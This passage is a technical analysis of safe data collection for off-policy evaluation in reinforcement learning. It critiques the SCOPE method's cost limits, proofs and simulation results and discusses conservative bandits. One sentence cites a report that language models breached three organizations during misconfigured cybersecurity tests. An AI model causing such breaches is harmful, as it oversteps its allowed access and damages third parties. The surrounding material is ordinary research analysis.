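Suppose each episode consists of a single action. With probability 0.01, π takes an action that crashes the equipment and gives a reward of −100. Otherwise it takes a safe action with a reward of 1. The value of π is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and the variance per episode is 100.99.

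The formula weights each action by π|q|, which is 0.01 × 100 = 1 for the crash and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for the safe action. The least-variance policy μ\* therefore crashes in 1/1.99 of its episodes, or about 50%. The variance is 25.5 times lower, at 3.96, but crashes are 50 times as frequent. An estimate within ±0.5 with 95% confidence takes about 1,550 episodes under π, with 15.5 crashes on average. Under μ\* the same precision takes 61 episodes, with about 31 crashes, twice as many as under π.

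Other behaviour policies do better than μ\* on this count. If a policy crashes with probability $x$, its variance is

$$V(x)=\frac{1}{x}+\frac{0.9801}{1-x}-0.0001 .$$

For small $x$ the first term dominates, so halving the crash probability doubles the variance and therefore the number of episodes needed. The expected number of crashes is proportional to $x\,V(x)$, which stays close to 1 for any small $x$.

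| Crash probability | Variance per episode | Episodes for ±0.5 | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,001 | 15,382 | 15.4 |
| 0.01 (π) | 100.99 | 1,552 | 15.5 |
| 0.1 | 11.09 | 170 | 17.0 |
| 0.5025 (μ\*) | 3.96 | 61 | 30.6 |

A policy that crashes a tenth as often as π needs a run ten times as long to reach the same precision, so it causes almost as many crashes in total. This is because only crashes provide information about the crash term. That term contributes −1 to the value, and after $k$ crashes its relative error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$. A half-width of 0.5 means a standard error of 0.255, which takes about 15 crashes.

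Switching from π to a policy that crashes 10% of the time shortens the run by 89% and raises the expected number of crashes by only 10%. Switching from that policy to μ\* saves about 110 more episodes but adds about 14 crashes, which seems like a bad trade-off in most plants.

An analyst who already knows that a crash gives exactly −100 can avoid crashes during collection by adding 100 to every reward as a baseline, which makes the rewards 0 and 101. The formula then gives a policy that never crashes, and the estimate is exact. This works only because the analyst knew both the probability and the consequence of a crash beforehand. If a crash really gives −200, the estimate is too high by 1, and the data can't reveal the error because they contain no crashes.

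More often, a crash is a chance result of an action. Suppose π takes a risky action 10% of the time. That action crashes 10% of the time and otherwise gives a reward of 1, while the safe action always gives 1. Even with exact predictions, a doubly robust estimator can't remove the variance of 918 that comes from whether the risky action crashes. If the behaviour policy takes the risky action with probability $x$, the estimator's variance per episode is 9.18/$x$ and the crash rate is 0.1$x$. The expected number of crashes before reaching a given precision is proportional to the product of the two, so it doesn't depend on $x$. Running π needs about 1,410 episodes and a policy that takes the risky action 90% of the time needs 157, but both crash about 14 times.

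### Variance times cost

The same calculation works for any kind of harm that adds up over episodes. Let $V(\mu)$ be the variance per episode and $C(\mu)$ the expected cost per episode. The number of episodes for a half-width $h$ is $(1.96/h)^2\,V(\mu)$, so the total expected harm is

$$H(\mu)=\Big(\frac{1.96}{h}\Big)^2\,V(\mu)\,C(\mu).$$

Dividing by the same expression for π leaves the relative variance times the relative harm per sample. A designed policy reduces total harm only if this product is below 1. In the crash example, it is 50.25/25.5, or about 1.97.

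The result is the opposite in the three-action example (target probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, mean rewards of 1, 10 and 10). Suppose only the third action does damage, one unit each time. The least-variance policy takes it about 41% of the time instead of 20%, so it does 2.06 times as much harm per sample as π. But its relative variance is 0.124, so its total harm is only 0.26 times that of π, or about 16 units instead of 63. Both outcomes occurred in tests by Chen and colleagues, where a design that ignored safety raised total harm on some simulated robots and lowered it on others.

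The rule adapts an older one from simulation, replacing labour with damage. Glynn and Whitt (1992), in *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Simulation Estimators*, trace the older rule to a 1964 book by Hammersley and Handscomb, which defined a simulation's efficiency as inversely proportional to its variance times the labour it needs. Glynn and Whitt support this with a limit theorem for large budgets. *Multilevel Richardson-Romberg extrapolation* (2014) calls the product of variance and unit cost the "effort" of an estimator. *Adaptive importance sampling via minimization of estimators of cross-entropy* (2015) tunes the sampling distribution to reduce a similar quantity, the inefficiency constant, as an alternative to minimising variance alone.

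Minimising the product gives a different policy from minimising the variance. For a single decision with mean squared reward $m(a)$ and cost $c(a)>0$, and a value $J(\pi)$ close to zero, the Cauchy–Schwarz argument from the least-variance derivation gives

$$\mu(a)\;\propto\;\pi(a)\sqrt{\frac{m(a)}{c(a)}} .$$

An action with four times the cost gets half the weight. Suppose an ordinary episode in the crash example costs 1 in wear and a crash costs 100. The best policy then crashes in about 9% of its episodes, for a total expected cost of about 1,860. Using either π or μ\* instead raises that to about 3,090, because the plant wears out slowly under π and crashes too often under μ\*.

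The formula for $H$ covers only the final run, so harm from any trial episodes used to design the policy has to be added. The formula also does not determine $h$. Halving $h$ quadruples the harm, which under π means about 62 crashes instead of 15.5. Whether the extra precision justifies this harm depends on how the estimate will be used, so Glynn and Whitt's full framework includes the cost of acting on the estimate as well as the cost of obtaining it. If the plant would then run π for 100,000 episodes, with about 1,000 crashes, a more precise evaluation could easily prevent more harm than it adds by averting a bad decision.

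### Damage that can be repaired

Research on safe reinforcement learning usually builds on the *constrained Markov decision process*, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. This process adds costs, and limits on them, to an ordinary sequential decision problem. Wachi, Shen and Sui compare seven kinds of limit in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024). One of the most popular is a cap on the expected total cost of an episode. Under this limit, costs add up over steps as rewards do, so the same methods can estimate both.

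Expected cost suits damage that money or time can repair, because the costs of different episodes can be pooled. In an example from *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), a policy does no damage in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 units in each of the other ten. The mean cost is 10, although no single episode has that cost. Over 1,000 independent episodes, the total is about 10,000 with a standard deviation of 950, so someone setting aside a repair budget can rely on the mean.

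For such damage, the total over the run is the figure to limit, because per-episode and per-step measures ignore how long the run lasts. One of the measures in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) is the cost rate, the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of steps. In the three-action example, π has half the cost rate of μ\* but does about four times as much damage to reach an equally precise estimate. A limit per episode still makes sense when repairs take time, because a workshop that can fix one machine a week can't keep up with a policy that crashes in every second episode.

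A limit on the average can also let a policy concentrate its damage in particular states. Suppose mild and hot days are equally common, and π has an expected cost of 1 on mild days and 9 on hot ones. A behaviour policy with expected costs of 0 and 10 has the same average of 5, but it makes the hot days worse, when the plant may already be close to its limits. Capping the expected cost in every state at that of π would prevent this. Chen and colleagues set a separate limit for every state and step, but the reason they give is that the problem is very hard to solve directly with a single overall limit. Separate limits can reduce precision because they exclude some policies that would be acceptable overall. They also limit only the expected cost, so the cost on a single hot day can still be much higher than 9.

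### Rare, severe and irreversible damage

Pooling makes no sense when a single bad episode is unacceptable. *SteinGate* (2026) argues that a limit on expected cost lets a policy offset rare catastrophic failures with many safe runs. One alternative is to limit the *tail cost* (conditional value at risk), the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 10%. For the policy with ten bad episodes in 100, the tail cost is 100, while the expected cost is 10.

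A limit on the mean cost restricts the tail only loosely. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) states that the average cost of the worst fraction of episodes is at most the mean divided by that fraction. To guarantee that the worst tenth averages no more than 25, the mean would have to be at most 2.5.

Tetteh and Fleming measured the gap between the mean and the worst episodes by training five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a budget of 25 per episode. The worst tenth of episodes came to 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Those figures somewhat overstate the gap, because the mean was also over budget in eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task. The clearest example is the ninth combination, which used constrained policy optimization and had a mean of 19, while its worst tenth of episodes came to 139.

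Tail cost is most useful for harm that varies in severity, such as the length of an outage or, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) suggests, the side effects of a medical treatment. It adds little when the harm either happens or doesn't. With a cost of 1 per crash, the tail cost of the worst tenth of episodes reaches its maximum once a policy crashes in 10% of its episodes, so a policy that crashes in half of them has the same tail cost.

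If the damage is irreversible, it makes sense to limit the probability that it happens at all. Wachi and colleagues describe a way to do this with ordinary expected costs, by assigning a cost of 1 to each visit to an unsafe state. The probability of at least one visit is never higher than the expected number of visits, so a limit on the expected number also limits the probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar cost and notes that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, an episode that spends 20 steps in unsafe states counts 20 times, which makes the limit much stricter than intended. The expected number of visits equals the probability of a visit when an unsafe state ends the episode.

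The limit has to cover the whole run, because small risks accumulate. To keep the chance of a crash over 1,552 episodes below 5%, a policy's crash probability can be at most 0.0033% per episode, about 300 times lower than π's. No behaviour policy can meet this limit and still produce the 15 or so crashes that the estimate needs. If a crash destroys the plant, knowledge about crashes has to come from a simulator, tests of single components or past accidents. An irreversible crash also invalidates the proof that the estimate is unbiased, because later episodes no longer start from the same conditions.

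Stricter limits require safety in every episode, with probability 1. Wachi and colleagues say that such limits usually increase safety and reduce reward. They cite Moldovan and Abbeel, whose algorithm must guarantee that it can always return to its initial safe state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends *shields*, which block unsafe actions, when the system must never leave a safe set.

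In policy evaluation, a strict ban also breaks coverage if π sometimes takes the banned action. In the crash example, the expected estimate becomes 0.99 instead of −0.01. The analyst can use other knowledge to assume a loss for the crash and add 0.01 times that loss to the estimate. If the assumed loss is off by 50, the result shifts by 0.5, which may be acceptable when the alternative is to crash the plant.

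Wachi and colleagues point out that many safe-learning algorithms meet their safety limits only once training has converged. Such algorithms are of little use for data collection, because the harm happens during the run.

### Limits relative to another policy

A fixed limit on expected cost may be impossible to meet if every available action does some damage. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the behaviour policy's expected cost to $(1+\varepsilon)$ times that of π, where ε is the safety parameter. The policy π always meets this limit.

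The limit is only as safe as π, though. If π crashes in 30% of its episodes, the limit allows the behaviour policy to do the same even with ε = 0. People often evaluate a policy because they don't yet know how it behaves, so perhaps nobody has accepted its level of harm. Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that language models did real harm while following their own policies in misconfigured evaluations. A limit set at those models' own expected cost would not have ruled out the breaches.

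The comparison can instead be with a *baseline policy*, one already in use whose expected cost is known and accepted. *SaVeR* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2024) limits how far a run's total expected cost may exceed that of the baseline. If the baseline's expected cost is 2 per episode and the operator tolerates 10% more, the expected total after 50 episodes may be at most 110. The limit applies after every episode, so a run can't begin with heavy damage and make up for it later. It suits losses that a business can absorb, such as lower revenue while a website tests a new policy on some of its users. It may also rule out running π itself for the whole evaluation if π is much more harmful than the baseline.

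## Minimising variance under a limit on expected cost

Chen and colleagues' method, Safety-Constrained Optimal Policy Evaluation (SCOPE), designs a behaviour policy to minimise the variance of the per-decision estimator. To limit harm, it keeps the behaviour policy's expected cost at or below (1+ε) times that of the target policy π. The method's main theorems are correct, although two of the proofs have gaps. The policy it finds is optimal only in a narrow sense.

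### The one-step problem

For a single decision, let $m(a)$ be the mean squared reward of an action and $c(a)$ its cost. SCOPE solves

$$\min_\mu\;\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2\,m(a)}{\mu(a)}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a\mu(a)\,c(a)\le(1+\varepsilon)\sum_a\pi(a)\,c(a),\qquad\sum_a\mu(a)=1,\;\;\mu(a)\ge0 .$$

Chen and colleagues assume that the action determines the reward, so their $m$ is the squared reward. With noisy rewards, $m$ also includes the noise variance, as in the earlier formulas.

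Since π always meets this limit, at least one policy is allowed. The objective is convex because each of its terms is convex in μ(a), and the limits are linear, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. A best policy exists because the variance grows without bound as the probability of any action that contributes to it goes to zero. Chen and colleagues infer that a best policy exists from convexity and feasibility alone, but these aren't enough, since 1/x is convex for positive x and has no minimum there. Because π is allowed, the best policy's variance can't be higher than π's.

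### The form of the solution

Chen and colleagues leave the problem to a numerical solver. Lagrange multipliers give the form of the answer directly, though this derivation is not in their paper. Let ν be the multiplier for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, and λ ≥ 0 the multiplier for the cost limit. Setting the derivative with respect to μ(a) to zero gives

$$-\frac{\pi(a)^2m(a)}{\mu(a)^2}+\nu+\lambda c(a)=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad\mu(a)=\frac{\pi(a)\sqrt{m(a)}}{\sqrt{\nu+\lambda c(a)}} .$$

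If the least-variance policy already meets the limit, λ is zero and the formula gives that policy. Otherwise λ is positive, and actions with higher costs lose a larger share of their probability. One can compute the policy by picking a value of λ, finding the ν that makes the probabilities sum to 1, and repeating with larger values of λ until the expected cost falls to the limit.

The multiplier λ is also the price of the limit, since it gives the rate at which the smallest possible variance falls as the limit loosens. Multiplying the condition above by μ(a) and summing over actions gives the variance in terms of the multipliers. If $C$ is the policy's expected cost, then

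$$\mathrm{Var}=\nu+\lambda C-J(\pi)^2 .$$

### Costs in the three-action example

In the three-action example, π has probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the mean rewards are 1, 10 and 10, and the noise variance is 1. Suppose the actions have costs of 1, 0 and 5. The second and third actions are equally useful for the estimate, but the second does no damage and the third does the most. The table shows the results under different limits on expected cost, including the number of episodes and the total expected cost needed for an estimate within ±0.5 with 95% confidence.

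| Behaviour policy | Action probabilities | Variance | Cost per episode | Episodes | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 20.44 | 1.60 | 314 | 503 |
| Limit with ε = 0 | 0.183, 0.533, 0.283 | 4.60 | 1.60 | 71 | 113 |
| Limit with ε = 0.1 | 0.185, 0.500, 0.315 | 3.64 | 1.76 | 56 | 98 |
| Limit with ε = 0.31 | 0.179, 0.437, 0.384 | 2.63 | 2.10 | 40 | 85 |
| No limit | 0.174, 0.413, 0.413 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 39 | 87 |

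With ε = 0, the constrained policy removes 77% of π's variance at the same cost per episode, mostly by moving probability from the first action to the harmless second one. λ is about 7.2, so raising the limit on the cost per episode by 0.01 would lower the variance by about 0.07.

For a given precision, though, the strictest limit leads to more total harm than no limit. Variance times cost, which determines that total, is 7.36 for the policy with ε = 0 and 5.69 for the policy with no limit. The limit lowers the cost per episode by 29% but requires 81% more episodes. An operator who can't tolerate more than 1.6 units of damage in an average episode has to accept the higher total. An operator concerned only with total damage would do better without the limit.

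The policy with the lowest total harm lies in between, at ε = 0.31. The variance formula above shows how to find it. Variance times cost is smallest where a small change in $C$ leaves the product unchanged, which requires the variance to equal $\lambda C$, and therefore $\nu=J(\pi)^2$. The policy is then

$$\mu(a)\;\propto\;\frac{\pi(a)\sqrt{m(a)}}{\sqrt{J(\pi)^2+\lambda c(a)}} .$$

When $J(\pi)$ is close to zero, this becomes the earlier rule for the lowest total harm.

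### When the limit leaves nothing to gain

In the crash example, π crashes the equipment in 1% of episodes, and the only way to reduce the variance is to crash more often. If only crashes have a cost, a limit with ε = 0 caps the crash probability at 1%, so the best allowed policy is π. With ε = 0.1, the policy can crash in 1.1% of episodes, and the variance falls by only 9%, from 101 to 92. Crashing in 10% of episodes would reduce the variance to 11, but would require ε = 9.

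If π chooses between only two actions with different costs, and the behaviour policy must choose between the same two, then at ε = 0 either the least-variance policy costs no more than π and the limit has no effect, or the limit forces the behaviour policy back to π. With more actions, the behaviour policy can usually reduce the variance within the limit by trading one action against another. It cannot do so if $m(a)=\nu+\lambda c(a)$ for every action π takes, meaning that the mean squared reward rises linearly with the cost. π is then its own best behaviour policy at ε = 0. The closer a problem comes to this, the less SCOPE can reduce the variance without a larger ε, which is a drawback for plants where the informative actions are the damaging ones.

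A policy can also meet the limit by adding harmless episodes that contribute nothing to the estimate. SCOPE's search includes policies that take actions π never takes. Such an action has an importance ratio of zero, so it adds nothing to the estimate, but if it is harmless, it lowers the average cost per episode. Suppose an ordinary episode in the crash example costs 1 in wear and a crash costs 100, and the operator can also leave the plant switched off for an episode at no cost. With ε = 0, the best policy leaves it off about 80% of the time and crashes in about 9% of the remaining episodes. The variance falls from 101 to 61 with the same expected cost per episode as π. An estimate within ±0.5 then takes about 930 episodes, and the plant runs in only 184 of them. The operator could run just those 184 episodes and do the same total damage, so the other episodes help only if the plant needs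 the time to recover.

### Working backwards through an episode

For longer episodes, the natural problem is to minimise the variance of the whole episode's estimate while keeping the total expected cost below (1+ε) times that of π. SCOPE instead solves a separate problem for each state and step, starting from the last step.

At step $t$, the policy for all later steps is already fixed. SCOPE replaces the squared reward of the one-step problem with an *extended reward*,

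$$\tilde r_t(s,a)=q_t(s,a)^2+\omega_t(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\mu^*}_{t+1}(S_{t+1})\mid s,a\big],$$

where $\omega_t$ is again the variance of $v_{t+1}$ over the random next state, and $V^{\mu^*}_{t+1}$ is the variance of the later estimate under the constrained policy. This has the same form as $u_t$ in the globally optimal design, which SCOPE becomes if ε is so large that the limit never matters. The cost limit at each state is

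$$\sum_a\mu_t(a\mid s)\,q^c_{\mu,t}(s,a)\;\le\;(1+\varepsilon)\,v^c_{\pi,t}(s).$$

Here $v^c_{\pi,t}(s)$ is π's expected cost from step $t$ onward, and $q^c_{\mu,t}(s,a)$ is the expected cost of taking action $a$ now and then following the behaviour policy.

In the earlier two-step example, π first chooses between L and R with equal probability. L gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode. R leads to a second choice, again with equal probability, between an action with a reward of 0 and one with a reward of 10. Suppose the action with a reward of 10 has a cost of 1, all other actions have a cost of 0, and ε = 0.2.

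At the second choice, π has an expected cost of 0.5, so the limit is 0.6. The least-variance policy would always take the action with reward 10, which would exceed the limit, so SCOPE takes it 60% of the time. The estimate from there on has a mean square of 41.7, which becomes the extended reward of R. The extended reward of L is 25. Without a cost limit at the start, SCOPE would choose R 56% of the time. But R now has an expected cost of 0.6, and the limit at the start is 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.3, so SCOPE can choose R at most half the time. This is how often π chooses it, because the second choice has used the whole 20% allowance. The variance falls from 12.5 to 8.33.

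### Gaps in the proofs

Chen and colleagues prove three things about the sequential version: the problem at each step has a feasible solution, the resulting variance is never higher than that of running π, and the total expected cost is at most (1+ε) times that of π. All three are true, but the proofs of the first two skip a step of the argument.

To show that the problem at step $t$ has an allowed solution, the paper compares π's expected cost with (1+ε) times itself. But the limit concerns a policy that follows π only at step $t$ and the behaviour policy afterwards. The result needs an induction that starts from the last step. Suppose that the behaviour policy meets its limit in every state at step $t+1$. Then, because costs are never negative,

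$$q^c_{\mu,t}(s,a)=c(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[v^c_{\mu,t+1}(S_{t+1})\mid s,a\big]\le c(s,a)+(1+\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}\big[v^c_{\pi,t+1}(S_{t+1})\mid s,a\big]\le(1+\varepsilon)\,q^c_{\pi,t}(s,a).$$

Averaging both sides over π's actions shows that using π at step $t$ meets the limit.

The proof of the variance result has a similar gap. Its last line equates the variance of using π at step $t$ and the designed policy afterwards with the variance of using π throughout. These are generally different, but the first can't be higher than the second if the designed policy has no more variance than π from step $t+1$ onward. Working backwards from the last step again completes the proof. This shows that the designed policy's variance is no higher than π's. The paper's abstract says "lower", but the two variances are equal in the crash example with ε = 0.

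### In what sense the policy is optimal

SCOPE finds the best choice at each step, given the later steps and a separate cost limit in every state. The resulting policy is not optimal for the problem with a single limit on the whole episode. Chen and colleagues point out that the separate limits are stricter, but they still describe their method as learning "the globally optimal behavior policy with safety guarantees". In the two-step example with ε = 0.2, a policy could choose R only 30% of the time and then always take the action that gives a reward of 10. Its expected cost is 0.3, the same as SCOPE's, and its variance is 4.76 instead of 8.33. SCOPE can't use this policy because the policy's expected cost after R is 1, twice π's. With ε = 0, SCOPE does no better than π in this example, while a single limit on the whole episode would allow the variance to fall from 12.5 to 8.33.

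The separate limits stop a policy from concentrating its harm in particular states. SaVeR, Mukherjee and colleagues' method, limits only the total expected cost of the episodes run so far, so it does not prevent this.

SCOPE may not even find the best policy among those that meet its limits. Suppose ε is 0 and π chooses an action X 1% of the time and otherwise ends the episode with a reward of 1. After X, π splits evenly between two actions that both give a reward of 100, but one has a cost of 0 and the other a cost of 1. SCOPE works backwards and leaves this second choice even, because an even split adds no variance. X then has an expected cost of 0.5, so SCOPE can't choose it more than 1% of the time without exceeding the limit at the start. SCOPE therefore returns π, which has a variance of 97.

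Another policy takes the costly action only 10% of the time after X. This makes the estimate after X noisier, but it cuts the expected cost of choosing X to a fifth, so the policy can choose X 5% of the time at the same overall expected cost. The resulting variance is 53, and the policy meets all of SCOPE's limits. SCOPE doesn't find this policy because it minimises the variance at the later step without accounting for how a lower-cost choice there would allow a better choice earlier. This problem doesn't arise without cost limits, because reducing the later variance then never restricts the earlier choices.

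### Learning the policy from logs

SCOPE learns its policy from the same kind of logged steps as Liu and colleagues' design, with a cost recorded for each step. Fitted Q-evaluation estimates π's action values for reward and for cost. The algorithm then moves back from the last step. At each step, it fits $\tilde r_t$ to the logged data and solves the convex problem to get the action probabilities. The regression target for $\tilde r_t$ is

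$$2\,r\,q_t(s,a)-r^2+\sum_{a'}\frac{\pi_{t+1}(a'\mid s')^2}{\mu^*_{t+1}(a'\mid s')}\,\tilde r_{t+1}(s',a').$$

Like the targets for the unconstrained designs, this target needs no model of the transitions, but it does require the constrained policy in every logged next state. For 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, this means solving about 100,000 small convex problems. That is manageable because the formula above reduces each problem to a search for two numbers. With noisy rewards, the first two terms again have the wrong sign for the noise, and $R^2+2R\,v_{t+1}(s')$ should replace them.

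In their pseudocode and experimental details, Chen and colleagues mention estimating cost values only for π, but the limit in their theorem uses the cost of following the behaviour policy. With ε = 0, this difference can't make the behaviour policy unsafe. If a policy's choice in every state would be no more costly than π's, with π followed afterwards, then following that policy throughout is no more costly than following π.

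With a positive ε, the excess can build up from step to step. In the two-step example with ε = 0.2, using π's cost values gives R an expected cost of 0.5 instead of 0.6. SCOPE then chooses R 56% of the time, and its total expected cost is 35% above π's instead of the permitted 20%. Longer episodes can be far worse. Suppose π has a cost of 1 at each of 100 steps and ε is 0.1. The first step could add 10 to the cost because 100 still lies ahead, the next could add 9.9, and so on. The total could reach 605, although the limit is 110. One more backward regression for the behaviour policy's own costs, with the target

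$$c+\sum_{a'}\mu^*_{t+1}(a'\mid s')\,q^c_{\mu,t+1}(s',a'),$$

avoids this, and the algorithm already has everything it needs to compute it.

The theorems also assume that the reward and cost values are exact. With full coverage, errors in the reward values only reduce precision, but errors in the cost values can push harm during collection above the limit. In the three-action example, suppose the third action's cost is estimated from the logs as 2.5 instead of 5. With ε = 0, SCOPE then takes the actions with probabilities of about 0.175, 0.455 and 0.37. Under the estimated costs, this policy has an expected cost of 1.1 per episode, the same as π. Its true expected cost is 2.03, 27% above π's 1.6.

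Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a very small log can make the learned policy inaccurate, and they recommend running π in that case. A large log can also be misleading if the plant has changed since it was collected. Chen and colleagues' later robust search allows for such changes but has no cost limit, so combining the two methods remains an open problem.

### Results in simulation

Chen and colleagues tested SCOPE in two grid worlds and on five simulated robots in MuJoCo. The grids measured 10 × 10 and 30 × 30, with episodes of 10 and 30 steps. They had 1,000 and 27,000 states, counting the time step as part of the state. A move went in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and otherwise in a random one. Rewards and costs were random functions of the state and action. On the robots, an episode had 100 steps and the cost was the size of the control signal.

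The table compares SCOPE with Liu and colleagues' design from logs, which has no cost limit. Each figure is an average over 900 runs in one environment, 30 for each of 30 target policies. The logs for each environment held 1,000 episodes from 30 policies that ranged from random to well trained. ε was 0 throughout. Variance and cost per episode are relative to running π. The total is the cost of matching the accuracy of 1,000 episodes of π, scaled so that those episodes cost 1,000.

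| Task | SCOPE: variance | SCOPE: cost per episode | SCOPE: total | No limit: variance | No limit: cost per episode | No limit: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 1,000 states | 0.547 | 0.861 | 472 | 0.460 | 1.602 | 738 |
| Grid, 27,000 states | 0.575 | 0.849 | 487 | 0.484 | 1.590 | 765 |
| Ant | 0.835 | 0.897 | 746 | 0.811 | 1.397 | 1,136 |
| Hopper | 0.596 | 0.930 | 552 | 0.542 | 1.523 | 824 |
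| Inverted double pendulum | 0.778 | 0.876 | 681 | 0.724 | 1.399 | 1,014 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.439 | 0.961 | 425 | 0.351 | 1.743 | 615 |
| Walker | 0.728 | 0.953 | 694 | 0.696 | 1.485 | 1,031 |

These totals agree with the variance-times-cost rule. For SCOPE on the smaller grid, 0.547 × 0.861 is 0.471, and the paper reports 472. The paper also has totals for robust on-policy sampling, and the rule gives all 21 totals to within 5 units. The main text has different figures for the grid worlds, 425 for SCOPE and 880 for the design without a limit. The rule supports the figures shown here, which are from the appendix table. The 425 may come from the inverted pendulum, where the total and the 57.5% saving match those in the text.

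The design without a limit raised the total cost on three of the five robots. On Ant, it reduced the variance by only 19% while raising the cost per episode by 40%, so the total cost was 14% higher than with π. On the inverted pendulum, it raised the cost per episode by 74% but needed so few episodes that the total cost fell by 38%. Robust on-policy sampling stayed close to π's total cost in most tasks, with totals from 890 to 1,063.

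SCOPE had the lowest total in every task. It needed 3% to 25% more episodes than the design without a limit, but the cost per episode was 36% to 47% lower. In the three-action example, the same limit increased total harm, so the result depends on how easily a policy can replace costly actions with equally informative, less costly ones, as it evidently could in these tasks. Chen and colleagues report no tests with a positive ε, so it is unknown whether a looser limit would have lowered the totals further.

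SCOPE's cost per episode was 4% to 15% below π's, although the limit would have allowed the same cost. This may be because SCOPE limits cost separately in each state. In some states the most precise choice also has a lower cost than π's, and SCOPE can't use the difference to allow a higher cost in another state. Using π's cost values would have a similar effect, since lower costs at later steps then don't loosen the limit at earlier ones. In either case, the policies probably gave up some precision that a single limit on the whole episode would have allowed.

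The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the limit, because Liu and colleagues' method is the one-step optimal design, while SCOPE takes its own later steps into account. Without the limit, SCOPE's recursion could have a lower variance than Liu and colleagues' method, so the limit may reduce precision more than the table suggests.

### How far the results carry over

Costs that vary randomly across actions are an easy test for a method like this, because a low-cost action is nearly always available and some low-cost actions will be informative. In a plant, however, large losses and damage tend to occur together, as in the crash example, where ε = 0 allows no gain.

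The grid-world costs are also odd. In both grids, the design that ignores costs had a 60% higher cost than π. Every episode had the same number of steps, so the two should have had about the same cost on average if costs were unrelated to the rewards or the target policies. The rewards and costs may have been related, or the target policies may have had unusually low costs, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

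For the robots, Chen and colleagues defined cost as the size of the control signal, on the grounds that large actions cause sudden changes in a robot's state. This is at best an indirect measure of damage. A robot that falls over gently has a low cost, and in the standard versions of Hopper and Walker a fall ends the episode, which reduces the recorded cost further. The behaviour policy also controlled only the first dimension of the action, divided into discrete steps, while the existing controller chose the other dimensions and was treated as part of the environment. Real equipment often has several settings that are harmful only in combination, and these tests provide no evidence about such cases.

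The totals leave out the episodes used to collect the logs. In the smaller grid, SCOPE saved about 450 of 1,000 new episodes but learned from 1,000 old ones. That saves data if the logs already exist and record costs. If someone has to collect them first, running π takes fewer episodes in total. The logs also came from 30 different policies, so they covered a wide range of actions. Logs from an old rule-based controller would leave the costs of many actions unknown, and SCOPE has no way to treat those actions more cautiously.

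The most important limitation of the experiments may be that they compare SCOPE only with estimators that have no baseline. In the three-action example, running π with a doubly robust estimator and exact predictions gives a variance of 1, so an estimate within ±0.5 has a total cost of about 25 units. The total rises to about 61 if the predictions are 7.5 for the two actions with a reward of 10. It is 85 for the best policy without a baseline and 113 for SCOPE with ε = 0. Adding a baseline doesn't change the actions taken, so the cost per episode stays at π's level, and no cost estimates are needed to keep it there.

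Liu and colleagues' tests of the joint design suggest that this advantage may not be limited to small examples. In grid worlds of the same two sizes, their relative variances for running π with a learned baseline correspond to totals of 450 and 541, compared with 472 and 487 for SCOPE. On the five robots, the corresponding totals range from 439 to 658 for the baseline, compared with 425 to 746 for SCOPE. The comparison is rough because the target policies and logs may have differed between the two sets of experiments. A cost limit could also be combined with a baseline by replacing $q_t^2$ with $(q_t-b_t)^2$ in the extended reward, which would leave the convex problem otherwise unchanged.

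## Staying close to a known safe policy when costs are unknown

SCOPE needs an estimate of each action's cost, but a new policy may take actions that don't appear in any log. The costs then have to be estimated during data collection, while the behaviour policy stays within the limit throughout. A common approach is to keep performance over the whole run close to that of a baseline policy, whereas Chen and colleagues set their limit relative to the target policy.

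### Saving up a safety allowance

The idea comes from *bandit* problems, where the same single decision comes up again and again. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any time. Let $g(a)$ be the mean reward of action $a$, $g_0$ that of the baseline action, and α the fraction the company can afford to lose. After $k$ rounds, the *safety allowance* is

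$$Z_k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}g(A_i)-(1-\alpha)\,k\,g_0 ,$$

and the limit requires $Z_k\ge0$ after every round. If the baseline earns 0.5 and α is 0.1, each baseline round adds 0.05 to the allowance. A round with an action that earns nothing uses up 0.45, which takes nine baseline rounds to save.

The simplest algorithm runs the baseline until the allowance covers anything a standard learning algorithm might lose later. Wu and colleagues improve on this with Conservative UCB, which switches between the baseline and other actions throughout. Because the mean rewards are unknown, it computes a lower confidence bound on the allowance, counting every past round and the action it is about to take at the lowest mean reward consistent with the data. If the bound is negative, it takes the baseline action instead. It counts an untried action as earning zero reward, so in the example it first experiments in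 round ten.

Trying even a good action uses up a large allowance for lost reward. In one of the paper's simulations, the baseline earns 0.5 per round and the best of four alternatives earns 0.6. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the confidence bounds fail with probability at most 1 in 10,000, and the observed average is always exactly 0.6. Under the simpler of the paper's two confidence formulas, the tries appear to use up about 100 units of reward before further tries start to add to the allowance, after about 800 tries. Building up that allowance takes about 2,000 rounds of the baseline.

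Enforcing the limit less often can reduce this loss. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), a successor to *Conservative Bandits*, tests an algorithm that checks the limit only at preset checkpoints, so its allowance can go negative between them.

### Protecting a benefit and limiting damage

These limits require a policy to keep only a fraction of the baseline's good outcomes, which can allow far too much damage. Suppose the baseline crashes the equipment in 1% of episodes. A policy that keeps 90% of the baseline's crash-free episodes can crash in 10.9% of episodes, about eleven times as often.

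If the operator knows only that a new action might cause a crash every time, keeping the crash rate at or below 1.1% requires α to be at most about 0.1%. The behaviour policy can then take that action only about once in 990 episodes until the data show that it is safer.

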